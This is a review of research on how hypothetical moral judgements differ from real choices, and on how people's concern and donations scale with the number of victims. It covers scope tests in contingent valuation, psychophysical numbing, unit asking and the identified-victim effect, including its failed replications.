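The virtual studies don't show what people would do if someone could really be hurt. In *What we say and what we do*, FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012) gave 20 participants £20 each and told them that another person was about to receive 20 electric shocks. Participants could pay up to £1 per shock to weaken or cancel it. They could keep whatever they did not spend, which the researchers would multiply by a random number, up to a total of £200. Participants met the other person, who was secretly working with the researchers, and felt a mild shock themselves. They then watched what they believed was live video of the other person's hand.

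Another 26 people read a short description of the situation and said what they would do. They said they would keep £1.53 on average, and only 7% said they would keep anything. Participants in the apparently real version kept an average of £12.52, and all of them kept something. When the researchers described the two versions to 88 other people, 74% wrongly predicted that people would do less harm when the stakes were real.

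Besides the stakes, the two versions differed in the choices people faced. Readers considered whether to keep their £20 or give it up to spare the other person, while participants in the real version made 20 separate decisions and could compromise on each. Someone who would pay £20 to prevent all the pain might still decide at each shock that paying 40 pence was enough.

A second experiment supports the idea that the procedure mattered. It added three hypothetical versions of the task. One had a longer description, one had 20 imaginary decisions on a computer, and in a "near-real" version participants also met the other person and felt a sample shock. People kept more money as the versions became more like the real task. In the near-real version, they kept about as much as people who thought the money and the shocks were real. That group had only 15 people, so the experiment could have missed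 a moderate difference. But real stakes alone can't explain the gap between hypothetical and real choices, because it nearly disappeared while the stakes were still imaginary.

More realistic descriptions do not always give better predictions, though. *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real* describes an experiment on whether people think a player in a small game show has more reason than an audience member to press a button that sacrifices one person's interests for others'. When the researchers staged the show, the difference between the roles went in the same direction as it did in an imaginary train dilemma, but in the opposite direction from when people read a description of the show.

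### Real choices between one victim and several

FeldmanHall's participants weighed someone else's pain against their own profit, whereas participants in the mouse experiment by Bostyn and colleagues had nothing obvious to gain from diverting the shock. People were twice as likely to refuse to shock the single mouse when the choice was hypothetical as when they believed it was real.

The experiment also tested whether individuals do what their earlier answers would suggest (Bialek, 2019). The 208 participants first answered traditional dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save five, and then faced either the real or the hypothetical mouse dilemma. In a reply to critics, Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2019) wrote that answers to the traditional dilemmas predicted what people said they would do in the hypothetical mouse dilemma, but not what people did in the real one. According to the original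 paper's abstract, the answers did predict some of what people thought and felt about the real decision.

People's answers on paper can differ on average from what they do in the laboratory and still predict who is more likely to act. For example, everyone could be somewhat more willing to press the button in real life, and the people most reluctant on paper could still be the most reluctant. In the mouse experiment, the averages differed and people's answers on paper also failed to predict their individual choices.

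One objection is that people might treat mice and humans differently. According to BPS, the researchers replied that the moral conflict is the same in both cases, and that participants' empathy for animals did not change the pattern of results. Another problem is that the traditional dilemmas asked about killing people, while the real choice was about a painful shock. Someone can refuse to kill one person to save five and still divert a brief shock from five mice to one without being inconsistent.

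Later research with human victims found more consistency between judgement and action. *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* covers the experiments on shocking one person to spare two. Participants' answers to traditional dilemmas moderately predicted what they did, and physical closeness to the potential victims made no significant difference. This is surprising if physical contact explains why people judge the switch and footbridge cases differently, though a shock is far less serious than pushing someone to his death.

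Participants made the same choice twice, and about a third switched the second time, mainly to share the pain more fairly. A single choice may therefore be weak evidence of someone's principles. A participant who shocks one person to spare two could be minimising the total pain, but if they then switch, they may be trying to treat everyone equally. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* makes a related criticism of the wider field, where researchers habitually classify action as utilitarian (aimed at the best overall outcome) and inaction as deontological (based on duties or rights).

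Dickinson (2026), in *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, replaced the people on the tracks with $1 bonuses belonging to other participants. The 301 participants had answered hypothetical trolley dilemmas four to five years earlier. Those who had consistently chosen to save the larger number of lives were more likely to save the larger number of bonuses. Those who had let more people die by doing nothing were more likely to let more bonuses be lost by doing nothing. The evidence of similar consistency was weaker for people who had actively chosen the worse outcome.

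Personality predicted choices less consistently. In the earlier study, traits such as psychopathy and sadism predicted more immoral hypothetical choices, but not more immoral choices about the bonuses. Personality measures also did not predict real choices in the mouse experiment. However, losing a dollar is a very small harm, and people may not treat it as a moral matter as they would a death.

### Why the gaps differ

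The table lists the experiments that compared average responses. It omits the later studies of human shocks and bonuses because they mainly compared each person's hypothetical and real choices.

| Study | Written or hypothetical version | Action | Direction of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navarrete and colleagues, virtual switch | About 90% sacrifice one (earlier studies) | About 90% | No clear gap |
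| Patil and colleagues, virtual dilemmas | Fewer sacrifice one | Possibly 95% | More willing when acting |
| Francis and colleagues, virtual footbridge | 10–20% accept or would push | 63–70% push | Much more willing when acting |
| FeldmanHall and colleagues, short description | Keep £1.53 | Keep £12.52 | More willing to profit from pain when acting |
| FeldmanHall and colleagues, near-real version | Keep about as much as in the real task | Keep £12.52 | No clear gap |
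| Bostyn and colleagues, mice | Twice as likely to refuse | Less likely to refuse | More willing when acting |

The results vary partly because acceptance starts at different levels. About nine in ten people already accept the sacrifice in the written switch version, so virtual reality cannot increase that share much. Only about one in ten accept it in the footbridge version, which leaves far more room for an increase.

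People also had different reasons to cause harm. In the money experiment, the attraction of real cash may have outweighed a principle that is easy to uphold when the choice is hypothetical. Nobody profited from killing a virtual man or shocking a mouse, so greed cannot explain those results. Francis and colleagues suggest that seeing the five potential victims makes the consequences of doing nothing more vivid, and that this can outweigh the aversion to pushing the man.

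The mock attacks seem to suggest the opposite, since performing them was more stressful than watching. But pushing a joystick doesn't feel like shoving a man, so virtual reality may have made the victims vivid without making the act feel violent. Pacific Standard's *A Hands-on Approach to the Trolley Problem* describes an experiment that came closer to a real shove, in which 25 participants had to press on a human figure to stop the train. The researchers still saw a difference between what people say and what they do, so the joystick is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

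People can also feel stress about causing harm and still cause it. Most of Slater's participants found the shocks unpleasant but gave them anyway, and Francis's participants pushed the man while their hearts beat faster. We therefore cannot infer that someone is indifferent because they harmed a simulated person, or that they would refuse to do real harm because simulated harm distressed them.

### Whether participants believed the stakes were real

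If participants realise that the harm in an experiment is faked, they are responding to another simulation. In the money experiment, people who suspected that nobody was being hurt would have had little reason to pay, which would exaggerate the gap between what people said and what they did.

FeldmanHall and colleagues excluded four people who expressed significant doubts. The rest were mostly convinced, averaging 1.85 on a scale from 1 (completely believed) to 8 (did not believe). The 15 most convinced participants still kept £11.75 on average. Participants with more doubt tended to keep slightly more money, but the correlation of 0.28 was not statistically significant. With only 20 people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.6. Doubt may have slightly increased the amount kept, but it could hardly explain a difference of £11.

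Knowing about Milgram's deception did not necessarily make people suspicious. One participant thought of Milgram during the briefing but concluded that researchers were no longer allowed to deceive people like that, so the shocks must be real.

The later experiments on people used real shocks, so researchers did not have to fake the harm, although participants could still doubt that it was real. The shocks had to be brief and safe, so people's choices about them are better evidence of how they would treat a stranger's minor pain than of whether they would kill one person to save five.

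## Measuring whether concern grows with the number of victims

People often pay only slightly more to prevent a large harm than a small one of the same kind. Economists have disagreed since the 1980s, mostly over surveys about environmental damage, about how common this is and how much of it is a mistake. Psychologists have found something similar with human lives, though part of their evidence has failed to replicate. In both fields, the results depend a lot on whether people see one number or several.

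### How a scope test works

A scope test checks whether people value preventing a harm more when the harm is larger. Researchers randomly divide people into groups, tell each group about a different amount of the same harm, and compare the answers. Similar answers suggest that the amount of harm made little difference.

A widely cited scope test was done after the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil off Alaska in 1989. Exxon expected the authorities to base their claim for damages on contingent valuation, a survey method that asks people what they would pay for something nobody buys or sells, such as the survival of wild birds. The company hired a team of economists to test the method. Kevin Boyle, one of them, later wrote that Exxon had not influenced their work, though the company clearly stood to benefit if they found the method unreliable.

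Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992), in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, asked shoppers at two malls in Georgia how much their households would pay, through higher prices, to put wire nets over waste-oil ponds where migrating waterfowl were dying. Depending on the version of the questionnaire, the nets would save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds, roughly the range of bird deaths in actual oil spills.

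| Birds saved | Usable answers | Mean payment | Median payment | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 288 | $80 | $25 | $187 |
| 20,000 | 286 | $78 | $25 | $132 |
| 200,000 | 281 | $88 | $25 | $166 |

The team compared each pair of versions using two statistical tests and found no significant differences. A few very large offers make the means imprecise, so a rough 95% confidence interval for the difference in mean offers between the smallest and largest versions runs from −$21 to $37. Even so, the offers are far from proportional to the number of birds, since proportional offers would rise from $80 for 2,000 birds to $8,000 for 200,000.

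The researchers excluded 350 of the 1,205 completed questionnaires. Most of these either named no amount or gave zero in protest, for example because the respondent thought the oil companies should pay. The researchers reported much the same results with other exclusion rules.

### The sensitivity exponent

The following formula is a convenient way to describe how quickly a response grows with the size of a harm:

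response = k × N^r

Here N is the size of the harm, k sets the general level of the response, and r is the sensitivity exponent. If r is 1, doubling the harm doubles the response. If r is 0, the size of the harm makes no difference. With two sizes of harm, we can find r by dividing the logarithm of the ratio between the responses by the logarithm of the ratio between the sizes. For the birds, this gives:

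r = ln(88 / 80) / ln(200,000 / 2,000) = 0.095 / 4.605 ≈ 0.02

The exponent could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.06 to 0.10, given the imprecision of the means. If we use the medians instead, it is exactly 0.

When the exponent is below 1, the total response depends on how the victims are grouped. Suppose r is 0.2 and k is 1. A report of 100 deaths then produces a response of about 2.5, so ten such reports produce about 25 in total. A single report of 1,000 deaths produces only about 4, although the same number of people have died. In general, splitting a harm into m equal parts multiplies the total response by m^(1 − r), so grouping matters unless r is 1.

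| Exponent | Response to 100 times as much harm | Total response to ten reports, compared with one combined report |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unchanged | 10 times as large |
| 0.02 (payments for birds) | 1.1 times as large | 9.5 times as large |
| 0.2 | 2.5 times as large | 6.3 times as large |
| 0.32 (deaths in wars) | 4.4 times as large | 4.8 times as large |
| 1 | 100 times as large | The same |

The last column assumes that people respond as strongly to the tenth report as to the first, but someone who reads all ten in a row may not.

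The exponent of 0.32 for war deaths comes from an earlier experiment on how people perceive death tolls, which *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues, 1996) describes. With that exponent, a war with nine times as many deaths would seem only about twice as great, although the paper gives the ratio as about three. When the experimenters presented the same casualties as deaths per day instead of deaths per war, the exponent rose to 0.99, which means the perceived toll grew almost in proportion to the number of deaths.

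Exponents are easiest to interpret when people answer in money or on another scale without an upper limit. The readers in Konis's experiment rated the dentist's guilt at about 7 out of 10 when he neglected one patient, so they could not have rated it ten times as high when he neglected ten. An exponent also doesn't measure how much someone cares overall. A person who would pay one cent to save one life and ten dollars to save a thousand has an exponent of 1, but does not seem to value any of those lives very much.

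### The dispute over contingent valuation

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman suggested in 1986 that contingent valuation might be insensitive to the amount of damage, although Boyle describes his evidence as weak. In 1992, Kahneman and the economist Jack Knetsch made a fuller case, reporting that people would pay about as much for one part of a public service as for a much broader package that included it. They called this the embedding effect.

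Richard Carson, an economist who defends the method, replied in *Contingent Valuation Surveys* that researchers had used "embedding" to mean several different things, some of which economic theory predicts. For example, a swimmer who would pay $50 to clean up either of two nearby lakes might pay little more to clean up both, because one clean lake is enough to swim in. Carson preferred the term "scope", which he considered better defined.

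The dispute mattered legally because American courts and officials needed to know whether they could use these surveys to set damages. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) convened a panel under the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow. In 1993, the panel listed several faults that would make a survey's findings unreliable, including "inadequate responsiveness to the scope of the environmental insult" (Chapman, Bishop and colleagues, 2016, *On the adequacy of scope test results*).

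Many of the experts had worked for one side or the other. Desvousges, Kahneman and several prominent economists testified to the panel on behalf of oil and chemical companies, while Carson had helped the State of Alaska estimate its losses from the Exxon Valdez spill. These ties are a reason to look closely at how each survey was designed, though they don't show that either side was wrong.

In *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, Carson conceded that researchers can get results like those for the birds, but he denied that such results are typical and argued that most well-run surveys detect differences in scope. His best examples were two large surveys from 1994, in which interviewers questioned people face to face with extensive visual aids. Both found significant sensitivity to scope (p < 0.001). The shoppers in Georgia, by comparison, filled in a questionnaire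 on their own in about ten minutes.

Carson's evidence shows that scope insensitivity is not inevitable, but a statistically significant difference can be very small. If the true means in the bird study were $80 and $88, a survey with about 7,700 usable answers per version would have an 80% chance of finding the difference significant. A significant result would pass the usual scope test, although the exponent would be only 0.02.

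Desvousges, Mathews and Train (2012) made this objection in *Adequate responsiveness to scope in contingent valuation*. They reviewed surveys that included scope tests and concluded that only three gave enough information to judge whether the increase was large enough. In one of these, a 2009 survey about water pollution, Chapman and colleagues had found a significant difference, but Desvousges, Mathews and Train considered it too small. Chapman and colleagues replied that the critics had misinterpreted the survey and that this invalidated their criticism.

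Economists have not agreed since. According to an OECD review, the economist Jerry Hausman called contingent valuation "hopeless" in 2012 and argued that having no number was better than having one from such a survey. The review calls his choice of studies selective and points readers to several replies. In one of these, Carson (2012) presents the surveys as a practical way to value public goods that have no market price.

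Even if Carson is right that most good surveys detect sensitivity to scope, people's responses may still be far from the right proportion. We need to know what that proportion is before treating a low exponent as an error.

### When slower growth is reasonable

People have limited money, so their payments cannot keep growing in proportion to a harm. A proportional payment for 200,000 birds would have been $8,000, about a fifth of a typical annual household income in the sample, and refusing to pay that much does not show confusion about numbers. However, half of the shoppers offered $25 or less for 200,000 birds. Most of them could presumably have afforded a little more than people offered for 2,000, so limited budgets do not explain why the median stayed the same.

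Each additional unit of something may also be worth less than the one before, as with the second clean lake. Economists call this diminishing marginal utility. To explain the bird payments, though, the decline would have to be extreme. At the average payments, each of the first 2,000 birds was worth about four cents to a household, and each of the other 198,000 was worth roughly a thousandth of that. This might make sense for someone who wants the species to survive and does not much care about individual birds, provided none of the three death tolls threatens the species. It makes less sense for someone concerned about the birds' suffering.

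Diminishing value is harder to defend for human lives. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues argue that in most circumstances the hundredth life saved is worth as much as the first. People with limited budgets may still have good reason not to pay in proportion to the number of lives, but they can judge that 1,000 deaths are ten times as bad as 100 whatever their budget.

People may also have a good reason not to offer more for a larger project if they doubt it will work. Powe and Bateman (2004), in *Investigating Insensitivity to Scope*, asked some people about protecting a whole wetland and others about protecting part of it. A simple comparison gave mixed evidence of sensitivity to scope, but the evidence was much stronger after the researchers accounted for how realistic people thought each scheme was.

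*Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation* reports a similar pattern for oil spills. On average, people would pay 1,869 Norwegian kroner to avoid a very large spill and 1,086 to avoid a small one, but no other differences between spill sizes were significant. Sensitivity improved when the researchers allowed for people's doubts about whether the programme would work, excluded some respondents based on follow-up questions, and assumed diminishing marginal utility. These adjustments are reasonable, but trying several gives researchers more chances to find the sensitivity they expect. The adjustments would be more convincing if researchers chose them before seeing the data.

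With an adding-up test, researchers don't have to guess how quickly value should diminish. For a programme with two parts, A and B, one group says what it would pay for A, another what it would pay for both, and a third what it would pay for B if it had already paid for and received A. If people would pay $50 for A and then $20 more for B, they should be willing to pay about $70 for both, because the $20 already reflects any loss of interest after the first part and the money spent on it.

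Desvousges, Mathews and Train ran a test of this kind in 2015 and reported that the values people gave to the parts did not add up to the value they gave to the whole. Another economist has questioned their data and survey methods, so this result is unlikely to settle the argument. Still, the method tests for the right thing, because a low exponent alone is compatible with sensible preferences. If people value the parts of a programme much more separately than together, even after this correction, they are probably valuing it inconsistently.

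### Lives saved as a share of those at risk

Scope tests vary the size of the harm, but Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues kept the number of lives saved constant and varied how many people were in danger. If an extra death matters less when many others have died, then rescuing the same number of people should seem less valuable in a larger disaster. For example, if the response is proportional to the number of deaths raised to the power of 0.2, cutting deaths from 2,000 to 1,000 reduces it by about 0.59, while cutting them from 99,000 to 98,000 reduces it by only about 0.02. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues call this loss of sensitivity psychophysical numbing, because people's perception of brightness and loudness follows a similar pattern.

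In their first study, 54 students compared government programmes in pairs. Two of the programmes would each save 4,500 Rwandan refugees by providing clean water, one in a camp of 11,000 and the other in a camp of 250,000. The students never compared these two directly, but rated each against the same transport and employment programmes. On a scale from −6 to 6, where a positive rating meant a preference for the refugee programme, the small-camp programme averaged 0.45 and the large-camp programme −0.20. When the researchers asked where it was better to save lives, 44% said in the smaller camp, 42% had no preference and 14% said in the larger camp.

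In the second study, 162 students considered sending small and large camps a plane that could purify enough water to keep about 1,500 people alive. They rated the benefit at 6.46 out of 8 for small camps and 4.54 for large ones. They would have sent the plane to a small camp 93% of the time, but to a large camp only 59% of the time. These results exclude the 17% of students who mistakenly thought the plane would save substantially more people in a small camp.

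*Numbing or sensitization?* (Ziano, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) reports replications of both studies with 4,799 people in the United States and Britain. The second study replicated twice. Partial eta squared measures how much of the variation the camp's size accounts for after allowing for other factors. It was 0.62 in one replication and 0.24 in the other, compared with 0.55 originally. The first study did not replicate in any of three attempts. In each, people on average preferred to save lives in the larger camp, with effects of 0.06, 0.21 and 0.13.

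These reversals are hard to explain if people generally care less about each life in a larger disaster. The mixed results might come from a difference in the questions. In the second study, participants read that the plane would raise the share of water needs met from 5% to 50% in a small camp, but only from 5% to 7% in a large one. They then rated the benefit of sending the plane "to this camp". Some may have rated how much of the camp's problem the plane would solve, which does depend on the camp's size. In the first study, participants read the number of lives saved and the size of the camp, without percentages.

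This explanation is a conjecture, and it does not fully explain the decisions to send the plane, which would save the same number of people in either case. Ziano and colleagues discuss other possible causes, including participants' political views, their knowledge, and how they compared the options. The evidence supports a narrower claim than the original one, which is that people can give great weight to the proportion of lives saved but in some versions of the task favor saving a smaller proportion.

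### Judging cases alone or side by side

In separate evaluation, people judge one case without seeing the alternatives, while in joint evaluation they see several cases together. The shoppers in the bird study made separate evaluations because each read about only one number of birds. Participants in the virtual driving task made joint evaluations when they chose between hitting one person and hitting a group.

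In a third study, Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues asked 165 students to imagine running a charitable foundation. Three medical institutions had each asked for $10 million to treat a different disease. The diseases had killed 15,000, 160,000 and 290,000 people in the previous year. On a separate page for each disease, the students wrote down how many lives the treatment would have to save to deserve the money.

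About 65% of participants required more lives to be saved when the disease killed more people. Their median answers were 9,000 lives for the disease with the fewest deaths, 60,000 for the next and 100,000 for the one with the most. Another 28% gave the same number for every disease, with a median of only 100.

The same students then saw three treatments side by side and ranked them. The treatments would save 10,000 of the 15,000 people, 15,000 of the 160,000, or 20,000 of the 290,000. Now only about 16% favoured the treatments that saved the largest proportion, and most favoured those that saved the largest number. (The percentages in the paper add up to more than 100, so it is unclear how large this majority was.)

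The second task showed the students the treatments together, but it also changed the question. The first task emphasised how many people each disease killed and left the students to decide how many lives were enough, whereas the second told them how many lives each treatment would save. Either change could have drawn attention to the number of lives. A cleaner experiment would ask the same question in both formats.

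The refugee study has some evidence of this kind. Twenty-two of its students said that saving 4,500 people was equally good in either camp, but they had earlier rated the small-camp programme higher on average (0.93 against 0.41) when comparing each camp programme with the transport and employment programmes. With so few students, the difference was not quite significant (p = 0.06).

Joint evaluation, in which people see both cases together, can help distinguish mistakes from considered values. If someone gives the same amount for 2,000 and 200,000 victims but wants to change the answers after seeing both, the original answers were probably mistaken by that person's own standards. The 44% of students who said it was better to save lives in the smaller camp had apparently formed a view about it, and challenging that view would require an argument. A side-by-side comparison may also lead people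 to focus on the numbers because nothing else differs, so it doesn't necessarily reveal what they value.

News and charity appeals often present one disaster at a time, so people may be able to weigh the number of victims properly and still fail to do so when deciding how much to give.

### Unit asking

Unit asking, introduced by Hsee, Zhang, Lu and Xu in 2013, is meant to bring some of the benefits of comparison to a single appeal. A fundraiser for 20 children first asks people how much they would give to help one of the children, and then how much they would give to help all 20. Someone who has just offered $10 for one child may feel that $15 for 20 is too little.

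In the original experiments, people gave more to the whole group after answering the extra question. Later researchers repeated this result and extended it to appeals for animals. But in 2023, Maier and colleagues did not find consistent evidence that the method made people more sensitive to the number in need.

Another team tested unit asking in three experiments with 3,442 Americans. Participants imagined working for an international charity and rated projects to treat a parasitic disease in the Democratic Republic of the Congo on their importance, their priority and how much they deserved funding. The researchers averaged these ratings into a score for motivation to help, from 0 to 100. In the first two experiments, the unit-asking groups first rated a project that would help one person (or three, in one group), then a separate project that would help more people.

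| Experiment | Larger group | First question in the unit-asking group | Score without unit asking | Score with unit asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 child and 3 adults | One or three people in a separate project | 71.9 | 67.1 |
| 2 | 20 children | One child in a separate project | 81.9 | 76.2 |
| 2 | 20 adults | One adult in a separate project | 77.6 | 70.8 |
| 3 | 20 children | One child in a separate project | 82.1 | 79.8 |
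| 3 | 20 children | One of the same 20 children | 82.1 | 87.3 |

Unit asking backfired in the first experiment and in both comparisons shown from the second. It made no significant difference when the larger group in the second experiment included both children and adults. The researchers suspected participants had treated the two projects as competing for the same money, or felt they had already done their part by supporting the first.

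The third experiment tested whether the separate projects were the problem. When participants first read about all 20 children and then thought about one of them, unit asking raised the score by about five points. When the single child belonged to a separate project, the score did not differ significantly from the control group's.

The two questions may not always need to concern the same project. Johnson and Finkel (2023) asked how much the United States should spend to prolong 100 American lives. People named larger amounts if they had first answered a question about prolonging one American's life, although the researchers had not said that this person was one of the 100. Participants may still have thought of the person and the 100 as one group.

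The successful result is also limited because the main conclusions rest on the motivation scores. The researchers considered their measure of willingness to pay unreliable in this setting, although most earlier work on unit asking had focused on money. People who rate a project as more important may not donate more to it.

A larger response to 20 children does not show greater sensitivity to scope, because unit asking might raise the response to a group of any size by the same percentage. In the formula, this would increase k and leave r unchanged. To find out whether the method changes r, researchers would need to ask some people about 20 children and others about 200, with and without the extra question, and compare how much the response grows from 20 to 200 children in each condition.

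## One identified victim against many, and what has replicated

Since the early 2000s, many psychologists have held that one child with a name and a face attracts more help than a large number of anonymous victims. Two of the experiments behind this view have failed to replicate, and the average effect of identifying a victim now looks close to zero. People still respond weakly to the number of victims, though. In one of the replications, participants offered about as much money for one sick child as for eight.

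### Three claims about victims

Researchers often run together three claims that need separate evidence:

- An identified victim gets more help than a statistical one (the identified-victim effect).
- One victim gets more help than a group (the single-victim effect).
- Help keeps falling as the number of victims rises (compassion fade).

People could give more to a named child than to an unnamed one and still give the same to one named child as to eight. They could also give less to two victims than to one, but give the same to any larger number as to two. Both claims about numbers go further than scope insensitivity because they require that help decrease as the number of victims grows, which means a negative sensitivity exponent.

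### An identified child against statistics

Identifying a victim usually means giving information about her, so people may respond to the information rather than to the fact that she is a particular person. Small and Loewenstein (2003) separated the two in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim* by giving no personal details. In their game, participants who had kept their money could pass some of it to others who had lost theirs. Participants gave more when the recipient, identified only by a number, had already been chosen than when the recipient was about to be chosen. In a second experiment, people gave more to a house-building charity when its letter said that a family "has been selected" than when it said that one "will be selected", although neither letter said which family.

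*Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2006) used a much larger contrast. The researchers paid 121 people at a Pennsylvania university five $1 bills for an unrelated survey, then invited them to donate some of it to Save the Children. Some participants saw a photograph of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl from Mali who faced severe hunger, and read that their money would go to her. Others read statistics about hunger in Africa, including that food shortages in Malawi were affecting more than three million children. Participants gave an average of $2.83 to Rokia and $1.17 in response to the statistics.

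The two appeals differed in scale as well as identification. Rokia's concerned one child and the other concerned millions, so a donor might reasonably think $5 would make a difference to Rokia but not to a famine. Small and colleagues acknowledged that this sense of giving "a drop in the bucket" might explain part of the gap in donations.

The researchers mainly wanted to know whether people could learn to be more consistent. Half the participants first read a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to specific victims than to statistics. They gave an average of $1.36 when shown Rokia and $1.26 when shown statistics. The lesson removed the inconsistency, but only by reducing donations to Rokia.

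Three further experiments, with 99 to 165 people each, supported this result. Rewording the lesson to say that people react *less* to statistics made no significant difference, so participants had probably not taken the lesson as a hint to give Rokia less. Adding the statistics to Rokia's appeal reduced donations from $2.38 to $1.43. In the last experiment, participants either solved arithmetic problems or answered questions about their feelings before seeing an appeal. Those who answered the questions about feelings and then saw Rokia's appeal gave $2.34, and no other group gave more than $1.54.

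Small and colleagues concluded that deliberation weakens sympathy for identified victims without creating any for statistical ones. The donations support this better than participants' ratings of their feelings do. In the first experiment, people did not report significantly stronger feelings about Rokia than about the statistics, and the lesson did not significantly change those feelings. Feelings and donations were more closely correlated among people who saw Rokia without the lesson (0.55) than in the other groups (0.33 to 0.39), but with about 30 people in each group, this difference could easily be due to chance.

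Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024), in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, tried to replicate the study with hypothetical donations. Identification had a partial eta squared of 0.06 in the original study. For the replication, the entry *Sympathy and callousness* in FORRT's public atlas of replications reports 0.000, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.000 to 0.003. The top of that interval is a twentieth of the original effect. The atlas lists no other replication attempt.

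This result also affects the finding about deliberation, because a lesson cannot reduce extra giving to Rokia if people do not give her more in the first place.

### One child against eight

Small and colleagues compared one identified child with millions of statistical victims, so they could not tell whether identification or number mattered. Kogut and Ritov (2005), in *The "Identified Victim" Effect*, varied the two separately. Students at the Hebrew University in Jerusalem read that either one sick child or eight would die without a new drug. The drug cost 1.5 million shekels (about $300,000) in both cases, and the hospital could save either all eight children or none. The researchers cut the group photograph into eight portraits, so the children shown alone were the same ones shown in the group.

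| Experiment | Details given | Mean for one child (shekels) | Mean for eight children (shekels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: hypothetical, 247 students | None | 47.17 | 44.11 |
| 1 | Age | 26.45 | 46.97 |
| 1 | Age and name | 73.19 | 44.74 |
| 1 | Age, name and picture | 83.90 | 43.48 |
| 2: hypothetical, 112 students | None | 36.1 | 45.4 |
| 2 | Age, name and picture | 52.9 | 29.9 |
| 3: real money, 78 students | Age, name and picture | 6.37 | 3.22 |

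Identification increased offers for one child but not for eight. In the first experiment, the single child received significantly more than an unidentified child only when students saw a picture. Without identifying details, one child had no consistent advantage over eight, so the experiments supported a preference for one identified child but not for single victims in general.

Erlandsson (2021), in *Seven (weak and strong) helping effects systematically tested*, calls an effect weak when the options are equally efficient and strong when they are not. Kogut and Ritov's students showed a strong effect, which is a demanding version of the claim. They gave more to save one life than to save eight, although the same sum was needed in either case, so they gave more where each shekel did less good.

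The averages were also unstable. A child described only by age received an average of 26 shekels, compared with 47 for a child with no details. That difference was not statistically significant, but it shows how far averages can move by chance when each group has about 30 people and a few make large offers.

In *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect* (2024), Majumder, Tai and colleagues repeated the second experiment with 2,003 Americans recruited online and analysed the responses of 1,835. They used the original photographs and added groups in which the children were explicitly American or Russian. Participants imagined having earned $5 and said how much of it they would donate.

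The interaction between identification and number had a partial eta squared of 0.062 in the original study and 0.00 in the replication. In the replication, neither the number of children nor the presence of identifying details significantly affected donations, distress or sympathy. Participants did offer less to Russian children than to American ones (d = 0.24), so the questionnaire could detect at least some modest differences.

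The $5 limit is a weakness because it kept the replication from detecting concern proportional to the number of children. Average offers were already about $3, and around 36% of participants who saw identified American children offered the full amount. Even if everyone had offered $3 for one child and $5 for eight, the sensitivity exponent would have been only about 0.25. Participants still had room to offer more for eight children than for one, but on average they did not offer significantly more.

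### From one child to two

Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues proposed in *Compassion Fade* (2014) that sympathy and help may begin to decline with the second victim. In their first experiment, 208 Swedish students read about a girl called Rokia, a boy called Moussa, or both, and said how much of 70 kronor they would give. They offered 37.7 kronor on average for one child and 26.3 for two.

With real money, the difference was much smaller. A further 168 students gave 24.5 kronor to one child and 21.5 to two. Västfjäll and colleagues reported this difference as significant at the 5% level, but it is significant only on a one-sided test, which checks for a difference only in the predicted direction. On the more usual two-sided test, p is about 0.10.

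A third experiment gives better evidence of a decline. Each of 107 students saw appeals for one, two and eight children, knowing that one of their decisions, picked at random, would determine a real donation. On average, they gave 24.9, 23.4 and 21.3 kronor. Sensors on their cheeks detected less activity in a muscle used for smiling when the appeal was for more than one child, which the researchers interpreted as a loss of positive feeling.

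The downward trend was statistically significant but slight. Donations fell by about 14% from one child to eight, which gives an exponent of −0.08, hard to distinguish from 0 in practice. The amount per child fell much more, from 24.9 kronor to 2.7, but most of that fall would have occurred even if total donations had stayed the same.

How the children were grouped mattered more. In a hypothetical experiment with 131 students, average offers were 31.8 kronor for one child, 25.9 for two unrelated children and 20.0 for eight. When the eight children appeared together in one photograph as a family, the average was 32.1. These figures are rough because each group had only about 26 students. Students also thought the family of eight was in greater need of help than the eight unrelated children were.

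Västfjäll and colleagues extended the idea to preventing deaths by asking 559 American students to choose between two plans for a toxic leak. One plan would lead to either 40 or 60 deaths, and the other to either 150 deaths or none. About half chose the plan that offered a chance of no deaths. When that plan's best outcome was changed from no deaths to the death of one named engineer, only 34% chose it. The share was 33% with two named engineers and 40% with three, but that rise was not significant. The drop to 34% seems to show a strong aversion to losing one identified person, but the change also removed the chance that nobody would die, which many students had given as their reason for choosing the plan. A version with one unnamed death would have separated these explanations.

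Meier's *Compassion for all* found the opposite of compassion fade in real fundraising. On the crowdfunding site GoFundMe, appeals for larger groups raised more money. This may be because visitors to the site see several appeals at once, as in joint evaluation. In another 2005 paper, Kogut and Ritov had found that people gave similar amounts to an individual and a group when they saw both appeals. But the GoFundMe appeals were not randomly assigned to donors, and larger groups may have raised more because they had more friends to ask.

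### What the meta-analyses add

Majumder and colleagues describe a meta-analysis by Lee and Feeley (2016) that combined 41 effects from 22 experiments. It found an average correlation of 0.05 between identifying a victim and receiving help, which accounts for only about a quarter of one percent of the variation in help received. The three studies with the most statistical power found almost no effect. One of them, with 12,802 participants, found a correlation of 0.004.

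Small studies with striking results are more likely to appear in journals, which can make an average effect look larger than it is. Maier and colleagues reanalysed Lee and Feeley's data to allow for this publication bias. They found moderate evidence of it, and the estimated correlation fell to 0.002, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.004. The data were about 15 times more likely if there was no effect than if there was one.

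An average near zero could hide a real effect in particular cases. Lee and Feeley found that the effect was more reliable for a single victim, and for appeals that asked for money and showed a photograph of a poor child who bore little responsibility for the situation. Rokia's appeal has all of these features, but Maier and colleagues failed to replicate the study that used it. Researchers who compare many kinds of appeal are also likely to find some that seem to work better just by chance.

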